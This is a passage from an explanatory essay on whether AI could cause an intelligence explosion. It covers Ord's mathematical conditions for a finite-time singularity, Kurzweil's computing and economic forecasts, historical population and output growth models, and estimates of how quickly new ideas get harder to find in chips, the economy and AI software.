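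In a sequel, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) showed that any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, and that an exponent closer to 1 only delays it. In the laboratory above, p = 1.01 would put the singularity 144 years in the future, and the tenth doubling would take only 6 percent less time than the first. Such a singularity follows from the equation but has hardly any practical meaning, because p would have to stay the same for more than a century.

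### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, any growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity at some date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of using a power of A. His main counterexample, which Moravec had also explored, is

dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate is now log A, which rises without limit, so the doubling time keeps shrinking, but there is no singularity. If we choose the unit of time so that log A doubles every year, A squares every year. Starting from 2, it reaches 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, then passes four billion in the fifth year. Each squaring takes a full year and leaves A finite, so A never reaches infinity in a finite time.

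Ord's general test works for any rule dA/dt = f(A) in which f(A) stays positive. A small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the total time from the starting level to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A). If this total is finite, the curve has a finite-time singularity. The total is finite when f(A) is A^1.5 and infinite when it is A log A. A small change to f(A) can reverse the result, since the total is finite again for A(log A)².

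Growth like A log A could arise in real research. Ord's example is a population of AI researchers who learn a little from each other, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number. Kurzweil preferred this kind of equation because it avoids infinite knowledge in a finite world. But Ord thinks only a narrow range of rules gives such growth, as long as feedback is instantaneous. Even a mild tendency for ideas to get harder to find would push a loop out of that range.

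Still, the example shows how little can be learned from a short record. The first three doublings take 1, 0.58 and 0.42 years on the squaring curve, and 0.85, 0.60 and 0.42 years for the laboratory with β = 0.5. After those three doublings, an observer with noisy data would struggle to tell the two apart, though the laboratory's curve reaches infinity about a year later and the squaring curve never does. Ord concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity from measurements over a limited period without strong assumptions about the shape of the equation. A measured p above 1 is still some evidence that a loop will keep accelerating. But p can change, as Cunningham and colleagues stress, so its trend may matter as much as its current value.

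### Each turn of the loop takes time

A differential equation treats feedback as instantaneous, so that the slightest improvement in A immediately speeds up the search for the next one. Real AI systems don't improve like that. A better training method helps with further research only after someone has used it to train a model, tested the model and put it to work. Ord therefore counts turns of the loop. If A_n is the level after n turns, then

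A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

If f(A) = A², A starts at 1 and time is measured in years, continuous feedback takes A to infinity after exactly one year. If each turn of the loop takes a year instead, A is 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is still much faster than exponential growth. But however fast f grows, A is finite at every date, because only finitely many turns have happened by then and each adds a finite amount.

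A singularity becomes possible again if the turns get shorter. Let T_n be the generation time of the nth turn and ΔA_n the amount that A gains in it. Ord's theorem states that A has a finite-time singularity if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … adds up to a finite time.
- ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … grows beyond every limit.

Ord calls the condition on the gains the "boundlessness condition" and the condition on time the "Zeno condition", after the Greek philosopher whose runner must cover infinitely many ever-shorter stretches to finish a race. The proof starts with what happens if the Zeno condition fails. The generation times then add up to infinity, so only finitely many turns happen before any given date, and their total gain is finite. If the boundlessness condition fails, the gains have a finite sum, so A stays below some level however many turns there are.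 If both conditions hold, infinitely many turns happen before a definite date, and A passes every level by then.

Generation times can shrink towards zero and still fail the Zeno condition, which requires their sum to be finite. If the first generation takes 1 year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the times add up to 2 years. If the generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they also become arbitrarily short, but their sum grows without limit. The size of the gains matters much less. Even if A gains only 1 in the first generation, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on, it eventually passes every level.

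In the continuous models, the outcome depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Ord's theorem implies that once the loop has discrete turns, a singularity depends mainly on how short those turns can become. Ord suggests that regulators might require leading laboratories to report the length of each turn, called the generation time. Doubling time is no substitute, because it can fall towards zero while the generation time stays the same, if each turn brings more doublings than the one before.

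However, whether a model has a singularity is a poor guide to how dramatic its growth will be. Suppose the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to A. Both conditions hold, and A becomes infinite after about 100 years, but it gains only about 69 in the first 50. In the example with f(A) = A² and yearly turns, there is no singularity, but A passes three million in five years. That growth would be far more alarming to live through. Ord warns that progress could become dangerously fast without a singularity.

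Burtsev reaches a compatible result by adding a delay to a continuous model: the time before an improvement leads to better research. Once research is fast enough, this delay becomes the limit, and a small gain multiplies by at most the reproduction number during each delay. With a reproduction number of 2 and a delay of six months, the gain's effects can double at most twice a year, however many chips and researchers the laboratory adds.

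### Shortest turns and highest levels

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real infinity. A model can be useful even if it eventually fails. Exponential growth, for example, describes bacteria in a dish well until the food runs low. A hyperbola might describe AI progress well for only a few years and still cover an enormous range of capability, because so much of the rise happens near the end. Then some limit constrains progress, and the shape of the curve depends on what kind of limit it is.

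One likely limit is a shortest possible generation time. Some loops take seconds, as when an AI system rewrites the software that feeds it instructions and tools. Ord estimates that improving the main stage of model training takes months, and that developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system and soon run out of improvements to make, so continued progress also depends on the slower ones. Those can probably get much faster, but Ord thinks each will eventually reach a minimum time.

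Suppose each turn of the loop doubles A, the first turn takes 12 months, and each later turn takes 20 percent less time than the one before. With no floor on the length of a turn, infinitely many turns fit into 60 months, and A becomes infinite. If no turn can take less than a month, the first 12 turns take about 56 months, and A then doubles every month. This growth is exponential, so there is no singularity, but it is still an intelligence explosion in the wider sense, because A doubles in a month instead of the year it took at first.

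Ord expects something like this sequence. At first, A grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, at machine speed. Finally, A levels off as it approaches a ceiling. This sequence assumes that each turn of the loop multiplies A by about the same factor. If each turn added only a fixed amount, A would grow linearly during the machine-speed phase.

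The ceiling could be far below any ultimate limit of intelligence. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the most that can be learned from the available training data. An explosion might also stop earlier because of a weakness in the AI that began it. A breakthrough could raise some of these ceilings, so the curve might level off and later climb again.

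How much warning people would get depends on how the ceiling slows progress. In the usual textbook model, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling A has used up. At 1 percent of the ceiling, A still grows at 99 percent of full speed, so the slowdown becomes obvious only in the last few doublings. Forethought instead lowers r by a fixed amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress then stops accelerating as soon as r falls below 1. If r starts at 2, that happens after half of the doublings, and if it starts at 1.2, after only a sixth of them. Forethought acknowledges that this assumption could be too aggressive or too conservative, and there is little evidence to choose between the two models.

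### When infinity means 100 percent

A singularity can also result from the choice of measure. Suppose an AI system gets 90 percent of its tasks right and its error rate falls by one percentage point a month. Its score rises in a straight line and reaches 100 percent after ten months. But the average number of tasks between errors is 10 at the start, 20 after five months, 50 after eight, 100 after nine and infinite after ten. This second measure follows the growth equation exactly, with p = 2, even though the system does nothing to improve itself.

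Ord, who uses reliability as an example, calls this a "coordinate singularity", a term from physics. In Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, the equations went to infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that the choice of coordinates caused this. Changing to a measure with a maximum can remove a singularity, though taking a logarithm cannot.

Some popular measures of AI progress have this weakness. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. This "time horizon" behaves somewhat like the number of tasks between errors. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, but it might still be poor at learning on the job, and another model might do the same work with far less compute.

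Ord has a similar doubt about algorithmic efficiency, the A in most of these equations. He thinks that even with unlimited efficiency, performance might level off on work that a computer cannot check.

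## What the long history of growth shows

Some proponents of an intelligence explosion argue that it would continue a historical pattern in which progress sped up because its products helped to make more progress. They cite two records. The first covers about a century of computing hardware, and Kurzweil extended its trend to technology as a whole. The second covers thousands of years of world population and output, and several researchers have fitted versions of the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p to these data.

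### Kurzweil's curve for computing

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000, adjusted for inflation, would buy for 49 well-known calculators and computers of the twentieth century. These machines used five successive hardware technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covers only the last of these. The points curved upwards on a scale where exponential growth makes a straight line. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the end of the century.

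Kurzweil explained the growth as a chain of S-curves. Each technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as it nears its limits. Engineers then switch to another technology, so growth continues. He expected chips to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

He also wrote down a feedback model. As in Moravec's, growth is exponential when computing power rises in proportion to knowledge. Kurzweil added spending on computers. If spending grows exponentially as well, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The curve he fitted to the 49 machines was

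log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

This gives a doubling time of about 4.1 years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000 and less than 11 months today. Kurzweil put the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, and concluded that $1,000 would buy that much around 2023 and the capacity of all human brains around 2049.

The first predicted date has passed. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top consumer graphics card in 2023, cost about $1,600 and did about 83 trillion standard calculations per second. That is about 52 trillion per $1,000, nearly 400 times fewer than predicted. Even in its fastest low-precision mode, the card fell short by a factor of more than ten. Measured from the curve's value for 2000, computing per dollar still grew very fast, doubling every 1.6 years for standard calculations and every 1.2 years for low-precision ones, but the growth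 stopped accelerating.

The curve is also weaker evidence for self-improvement than it looks. In Kurzweil's model the acceleration comes from rising spending, and the research effort behind Moore's law grew too, so the record doesn't show how fast computing would have improved with fixed resources. The four past switches between technologies also don't guarantee a fifth.

### Milestones and hindsight

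Kurzweil extended the pattern to all technology. Early steps such as fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, he wrote, while by the year 1000 a paradigm shift took only a century or two, and by 2000 only a few years. He concluded that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. This pattern is harder to measure than computing per dollar, because what counts as a paradigm shift depends on who makes the list.

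In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plotted milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, comparing how long ago each happened with the time until the next. On logarithmic scales they fall close to a straight line that points to a singularity. But a historian looking back can produce the same line by choosing milestones that are closer together near the present. Suppose the historian lists milestones a billion years ago, 100 million years ago, 10 million years ago, and so on down to ten years ago. The gap to the next milestone is always 90 percent of the milestone's age, so the line is perfectly straight. It points to a singularity at the time of writing, so a historian in 1800 could have made a similar chart that pointed to 1800.

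When accused of picking convenient events, Kurzweil responded by using lists from fifteen other sources. This addresses his own bias but not one that all the lists share, since everyone knows the recent past in more detail. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose compilation of milestones Kurzweil used, argued that an S-curve also fits the milestones, in which case the pace of change is near its peak and will fall.

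### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

Counts of people avoid some of this trouble. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula for world population in *Science*. Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations because the animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people, who can communicate and cooperate, might instead multiply faster as their numbers grow. They took 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a growth rate proportional to a power of population. The best fit made the growth rate almost exactly proportional to population itself, which means a growth exponent p of about 2.

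With p = 2, population doubles each time the remaining time halves. The formula is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and it reaches infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. The paper gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, thinks the choice of date was tongue in cheek.

When that Friday came, about 8.3 billion people were alive. The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates for the middle of each year:

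| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1995 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

World population stayed above the formula's prediction for more than thirty years. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still ahead in 1994, halfway to doomsday. It fell below the prediction at about that time. *End of the world in 2026?* dates the escape from doomsday to around 2000, when the gap between population and the prediction became obvious.

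The growth rate departed from the prediction much earlier. Roodman notes that it peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved. Under the formula, the growth rate is roughly one divided by the number of years left, so it should have passed 2.1 percent around 1980 and 10 percent around 2017. For about 25 years after the growth rate began to fall, the totals alone still seemed to fit the prediction. It is therefore best to test a claim of acceleration against the growth rate.

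The formula had fitted two thousand years of data with a typical error of about 7 percent. According to the paper's calculations, Napoleon could have predicted doomsday to within 30 years. But the formula failed within a decade of publication because the process that had produced the curve changed.

### How people made ideas and ideas made people

The economist Michael Kremer described that process in 1993, building on work by the demographer Ronald Lee. It has four steps:

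1. A larger population contains more people who have useful ideas. An idea doesn't get used up, so everyone can benefit from it.
2. Better technology produces more food from the same land.
3. When there is more food per person, more children survive. Population grows until income per person is back near subsistence.
4. The larger population has more ideas, and the loop starts again.

Suppose output on fixed land rises with the two-thirds power of population, so that doubling the number of farmers raises output by 59 percent. Technology that is 1 percent better can then support about 3 percent more people at the same income. If technology also improves at a rate proportional to population, then population grows at three times that rate, so its growth rate is also proportional to its size. This is von Foerster's equation with p = 2.

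In this loop, growth can accelerate even if new ideas are much harder to find. The returns to research, r, are λ/β, using the terms defined earlier in Jones's equation. Because each gain in technology supports a population gain three times as large, growth accelerates whenever r is above one third. When AI improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates only if r is above 1. So even if Kremer is right about the past, his evidence doesn't show that a software-only loop would accelerate.

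Kremer tested the idea on population estimates that go back a million years, relating the growth rate between each pair of dates to the population at the start. Roodman (2020) reviews this work and the other historical models in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. He writes the relationship as growth rate = s × (size)^B, where B is p − 1 and growth accelerates if B is above 0. Kremer's estimates of B were 1.03 for the whole period and 1.22 for data up to 1960. According to Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a trend of this kind would have produced infinite growth rates early in this century if it had continued.

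### Why the loop broke, and how AI could restore it

The third step failed because people had fewer children as they became richer. Births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to the United Nations figures that Roodman cites. One explanation is that modern technology raised the value of education, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Better technology still raised output, but the extra output increased income per person instead of population.

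Without that step, the same theory predicts much calmer growth, as a colleague of Roodman's argues in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. As in Jones's model, even exponential growth needs an ever-growing number of researchers, so it isn't surprising that growth hasn't sped up since 1880. If output could create researchers again, the same models would predict acceleration.

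AI might restore the loop between wealth and researchers, because a richer society can buy more chips and run more AI workers on them, whatever its birth rate. Scott Alexander's *1960* (2019) describes this as turning money into researchers, which could revive the trend that ended when population growth slowed. The loop would also be faster than before, because copying an AI model takes hardly any time, while a child needs about twenty years to become a researcher.

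The argument is sound if AI workers can replace human ones throughout research and production, but historical population data can't establish whether they can. The new loop would also run through chip factories rather than farms, so the historical value of B is a poor guide to its strength. Kremer's theory does explain why growth could accelerate in one period, run steadily in the next and accelerate again later, without any change in how ideas produce more ideas.

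### Hanson's three modes of growth

In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a different shape for growth, based on output instead of population. He modeled world output as a sum of exponential curves, each of which eventually overtakes the one before. He estimated that the economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years while people hunted and gathered, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after industry took over.

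The first change sped up growth about 280-fold, and the second sped it up a further 60-fold. If another change of similar size followed, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. In a 2000 paper, Hanson suggested a doubling time of days or weeks and thought the next change could well come within a century.

Each mode is ordinary exponential growth, but a series of them can lead to a singularity. If each mode lasts for about the same number of doublings and is at least 60 times as fast as the last, an endless series of modes takes a finite amount of time. This meets the condition on time in Ord's theorem, and output also grows without limit.

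Two jumps are very little to extrapolate from, and the earlier one depends on guesses about prehistory. Hanson preferred newer estimates of early human population to the older ones Kremer had used. One of the newer estimates was half a million people for the period between 500,000 and a million years ago, but Roodman found that the density and land area given in its source multiply to 9.65 million. Roodman also points out an odd implication of the model. Because every curve in the sum runs through the whole period, industrial growth must already have begun among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, at a level too small to notice.

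### Roodman's model and its infinite economy

Roodman wrote his study for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. He asked what a forecaster would expect based on long-run history alone. His main series starts in 10,000 BCE with output of $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars) and ends in 2019 with $73.6 trillion.

His model adds chance to the growth equation. At every moment, output grows by an amount that depends on its level, loses a little to depreciation and receives a random shock, so a plague or a lucky invention affects all later output. In one of his simulated histories the economy explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it still hasn't exploded by 5000 CE.

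The best fit gave B = 0.55, about half of Kremer's figure but far above zero. Starting from the output of 2019, the median simulated economy becomes infinite in 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. In the simulations, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. Growth would be unprecedented well before then, with a 50 percent chance of reaching at least 30 percent a year by 2043.

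Some changes to the data have little effect on the date. When Roodman raised or lowered the ancient figures by as much as their estimated error, it moved only to 2043 or 2050. Adding recent data changes it more. With a series that stops in 2000, the median date for the explosion is 2031, and including the next 19 years of data makes it 16 years later.

The reason is the same as in von Foerster's case. A smooth curve with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 would have been growing at about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of 3.7 percent a year. The level of output was close to the curve, but its growth rate was little more than half the curve's.

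Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data before each date and checking where actual output fell in the range of simulations. If the model were right, the results should be spread evenly across that range. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and the four results since 1990 were all low. The Industrial Revolution was too sudden for a smooth acceleration with random noise, and recent growth has been too slow. The model does even worse with income per person, where the typical simulated history explodes by 6600 BCE.

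Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite. He points out that the model treats investment and invention as instantaneous and ignores natural resources. When he gave a similar model a stock of resources that production uses up, output shot upwards and then collapsed to zero. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable, both upwards and downwards, than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. This claim is much weaker than a predicted date for infinite output, and the evidence supports it better.

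### One curve or a few jumps?

Garfinkel, who studies the long-term effects of AI, reviewed the data behind these models and found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend. Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel agrees that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a single transition explains this at least as well as a continuous acceleration that began with farming.

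Most population series for the distant past agree to within about 30 percent, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate because, according to Roodman, their compilers largely copied and adjusted earlier figures. His own output series has a similar weakness. For dates before 1500 with no income estimate, he assumed that income rose and fell with population. His figures therefore show world income per person dropping slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death. A growth model fitted to such numbers partly reflects the assumptions about growth used to produce them.

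The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment, accepting Garfinkel's main point about the data. An error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of the year 1 would remove the apparent speed-up over the following 1,500 years, and the real error could be larger. But he argued that discarding bad data should leave people uncertain, rather than convinced that growth came in separate jumps. A model with three exponential phases has more adjustable numbers than a single accelerating curve, so it ought to fit better. In Christiano's view, it still fits badly after 1500, the one period with decent data, when growth kept accelerating until the twentieth century.

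Roodman replies that Garfinkel mostly tested whether the growth rate was proportional to the size of the economy (B = 1), but any B above 0 leads to a singularity if it stays constant. Rejecting B = 1 therefore does little to settle whether growth leads to one. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* used another set of estimates and found growth rates rising roughly in proportion to the world economy, but Roodman's lower estimate of B, 0.55, would be enough for a singularity. He also grants that growth may have come in jumps, as his own check suggests. In Hanson's model, jumps can be just as explosive as a smooth curve.

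Holden Karnofsky, who has used the historical pattern to argue that this century could be unusually important, calls the fit reasonable but ambiguous in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. That seems about right for the period since farming began. Everyone in this dispute agrees that growth is far faster today than it was before 1700, but the surviving evidence probably can't settle whether it had been accelerating for ten thousand years before that. For forecasting, it matters more what caused the jumps in growth. If they had separate causes, such as farming and fossil fuels, another jump would need a new cause, and the argument that AI will be that cause can't rely on the historical curve.

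### Two centuries of steady growth

The best data, however, show steady growth rather than acceleration. Income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, by Roodman's figures, and economists often round the rate since about 1870 to 2 percent. At 2 percent a year, income rises almost twentyfold in 150 years. During that time Americans adopted electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet, and none of these permanently raised the growth rate.

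One can read this record as a reason to doubt that AI will cause a boom. The 2 percent growth rate already consists of the effects of new technologies, and it would have been lower without them. People who expect a boom tend to picture the effects of AI as an addition to that 2 percent. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), describes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's argument that AI may likewise be what keeps the trend going.

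Proponents of an explosion can reply that, on Kremer's theory, growth should be steady while people do the research and their number doesn't respond to output. If so, the steady record is compatible with a future explosion but isn't evidence for one.

Roodman adds that economists find steady growth harder to explain than acceleration. Standard models produce steady growth only if the modeller assumes that some input grows steadily for reasons outside the model. Population is the obvious candidate, but US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while income growth hardly changed. Without a good explanation for steady growth, nobody can be very confident that it will continue.

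### Kurzweil's economic forecasts

Kurzweil also applied his law to the economy, and those predictions can now be checked. In 2001, he wrote that the US economy could safely grow faster than the 3.5 percent a year that policymakers treated as the limit. He expected the underlying growth rate to double about every decade and recessions to be shallow and short. Doubling from 3.5 percent in 2001 would give 7 percent in 2011 and 14 percent in 2021.

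From 2002 to 2024, growth exceeded 3.5 percent in only two years, according to FAI. These were 2004, during the housing boom, and 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. The deepest recession since the 1930s came between them. FAI also notes that Kurzweil left the paragraph about 3.5 percent out of later printings of the essay.

In a post for Econlib (2005), the economist Arnold Kling proposed that if output per person in 2025 was more than five times its 2005 level, growth would have outpaced the rising cost of government benefits. He sorted the possible futures by whether advanced AI succeeded and whether the government cut pensions and health benefits. If AI succeeded, the country would become an "Affordable Welfare State" if it kept benefits, or a "Capitalist Utopia", in which careful households could pay for their own retirement, if it cut them. If AI failed, the country would face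 slow growth with cuts or an eventual fiscal collapse without them.

A fivefold rise in twenty years requires growth of 8.4 percent a year. Growth of 3.5 percent would have doubled output, and the United States fell well short of that. On Kling's test, the country is in the half of the table where AI failed. But his categories treat AI progress and economic growth as a single question, and AI has advanced enormously since 2005 without a matching rise in output per person.

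According to FAI, Kurzweil defends his view by arguing that the official figures miss most of the gains. A smartphone does far more than a computer that cost $3.1 million in 1963, yet it adds only a few hundred dollars to measured output. Many digital services are free. He values the time Americans spend on social media at the minimum wage and estimates the benefit at more than $1 trillion a year.

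The gains are probably real, but they are much too small to make the forecast correct. A trillion dollars was about 5 percent of US output around 2020, and Kling's test required an increase of 400 percent. Counting unmeasured gains also changes the prediction, since the 2001 essay was about measured growth. FAI observes that governments can't easily tax benefits that never appear as income, which weakens the hope that AI will pay off public debts. It therefore adds a possibility missing from Kling's table, in which AI mainly improves entertainment and people work less.

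These failures are strong evidence against predicting economic growth from a curve for computer chips, but much weaker evidence against Good's feedback loop, because no AI system before the 2020s could do a researcher's work. FAI offers a way to tell whether AI is starting to change the economy. It fitted a simple statistical model to US growth since late 2020 and calculated the range in which 99 percent of quarterly results through 2027 should fall if nothing fundamental changes. A quarter of growth at an annual rate of 5 percent would be within that range. A quarter at 10 percent would be far outside it and, unless the economy was rebounding from a crisis, would be strong evidence that the old trend had ended.

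## Whether new ideas get harder to find

Steady growth over the past century has required more and more researchers. Bloom, Jones (whose equation for research was given earlier) and colleagues measured the increase in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of people working to improve it. If 1,000 researchers improve a product by 5 percent a year, and 2,000 later manage the same 5 percent, research productivity has halved. To count researchers, they divide research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker, so spending on laboratory equipment is also converted into a number of researchers.

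For the US economy as a whole, technology is measured by total factor productivity, the output that a given amount of labour and capital yields. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while total factor productivity now grows more slowly than it did then. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year. At that rate it halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant.

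The national total could mislead because researchers now work on many more kinds of product than in the 1930s. If each product still improved as fast per researcher as before, the total would show a decline that didn't exist in any single field. So Bloom and colleagues also looked at fields one by one.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that each doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper also compared the yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat with the research behind them. For corn, research productivity fell by about 10 percent a year counting only research on better seeds, and by about 6 percent when research on protecting crops is included. Cotton was an exception, with research productivity rising slightly on the wider count. In medicine, a drug with a new active ingredient took about five times as much research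 in the mid-2010s as in 1970. Each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006.

The study covers fields where the researchers could match a technology with the research that improved it. They wanted to include the falling price of light, but generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to it, and they didn't know how to add up the research behind them. That makes the sample a little arbitrary, though it isn't obvious that the missing fields would show a smaller decline in research productivity.

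### Harder each year, or harder with each doubling

Research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year in chips and by 5.1 percent a year in the economy as a whole. Chips still show the mildest diminishing returns of the sectors compared below, because β measures how much harder research gets as the technology improves, not over time.

In Jones's equation with λ = 1, the growth rate of the technology is δL·A^(−β). Dividing by the number of researchers L leaves a research productivity of δA^(−β), which falls by about β percent whenever A rises by 1 percent. So

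β = yearly fall in research productivity ÷ yearly growth of the technology

If the technology grows at a constant rate, as chip density did, research productivity falls as fast as research effort rises, and β is the growth rate of effort divided by the growth rate of the technology. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.7 percent a year, while chip density doubled every two years, or 35 percent a year (both compounded continuously), which gives β = 0.19. In the whole economy, growth also slowed, so the calculation there should use the rate at which research productivity fell instead of the rate at which effort rose.

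| Technology | Growth per year | Fall in research productivity per year | β | Effort needed for the same growth rate after A doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 35% | 6.8% | 0.2 | 1.1 times as much |
| US farm productivity | 1.7% | 3.7% | 2.2 | 4.6 times |
| Whole US economy | 1.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 | 8.6 times |
| Corn yields (seed research only) | 1.4% | 9.9% | 7.2 | about 150 times |

The research effort needed to double chip density rose 18-fold, but over more than 21 doublings, so each doubling raised the required effort by only about 14 percent. The economy's productivity, growing at 1.6 percent a year, takes more than 40 years to double once.

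A feedback loop depends on the figure per doubling because each doubling of the technology enlarges the research workforce. With λ = 1, r is 1/β, or about 5 for chips and a third for the economy. But the 5 applies to a loop only if twice the transistors provide twice the research. Bloom and colleagues also measured chipmaking by its total factor productivity, which gives a β of 0.4 and halves r. For AI research, algorithmic efficiency is a more natural scale because gains in it directly increase the number of AI researchers.

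### Estimates for software

The simplest estimate of r divides the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the naive method and compare it with three statistical ones: linear regression, maximum likelihood and a Bayesian method for fields with little data. The last two allow for luck. Their main example is the free chess program Stockfish, which its developers updated constantly between 2013 and 2024. The computing needed for a given strength of play fell fairly steadily, apart from a sudden drop in 2020 when Stockfish adopted neural networks. A method that ignores luck could mistake that drop for a trend.

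The estimate of r for Stockfish is about 0.8. It is higher for other kinds of software, at about 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of constraints) and about 3.5 for SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. So even outside AI, the estimates for software lie on both sides of 1.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked what such figures imply for AI. They compared the speed of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the growth in the number of researchers. They concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so r is probably above 1. The value of r is very uncertain, and for the simulations in its follow-up report, Forethought drew the starting value from a range of 0.4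 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

Ho and Whitfill give the most detailed figures for AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They fitted Jones's equation to computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, measuring effort by the number of different authors who had published in each field. Their central values of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of these extend below 1, so in those subfields the data are compatible with feedback that fades.

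Cunningham and colleagues used the naive method on leading AI laboratories. They took algorithmic efficiency to triple every year, and research effort, including both staff and chips, to triple as well, which makes r equal to 1. This is convenient arithmetic more than a measurement, as one can see by putting in the other estimates of algorithmic progress that they list:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r if effort triples each year | r if effort doubles each year |
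|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (main stage of training, small models) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2.5-fold (same stage, largest models) | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3-fold (same stage, an earlier estimate) | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 10-fold (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Researchers have published all five rates in the first column. Staff at leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year. The ratio also estimates r reliably only while growth is steady. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A surge like that temporarily makes effort grow much faster, so the ratio would fall even if r had not changed.

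### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculated how fast AI would progress if Ho and Whitfill's central values held after full automation and nothing else slowed progress. The averages over the three subfields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency would then multiply the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling would take about 76 percent as long. The first takes about 4.5 months at today's pace. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as now.

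The value of λ means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never duplicated one another's work and were each more productive in a larger group. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies that found the opposite, fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers. If r stays at about 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months with λ at 1 and about 44 months with λ at 0.5. Much of the speed in the published result therefore comes from the high λ.

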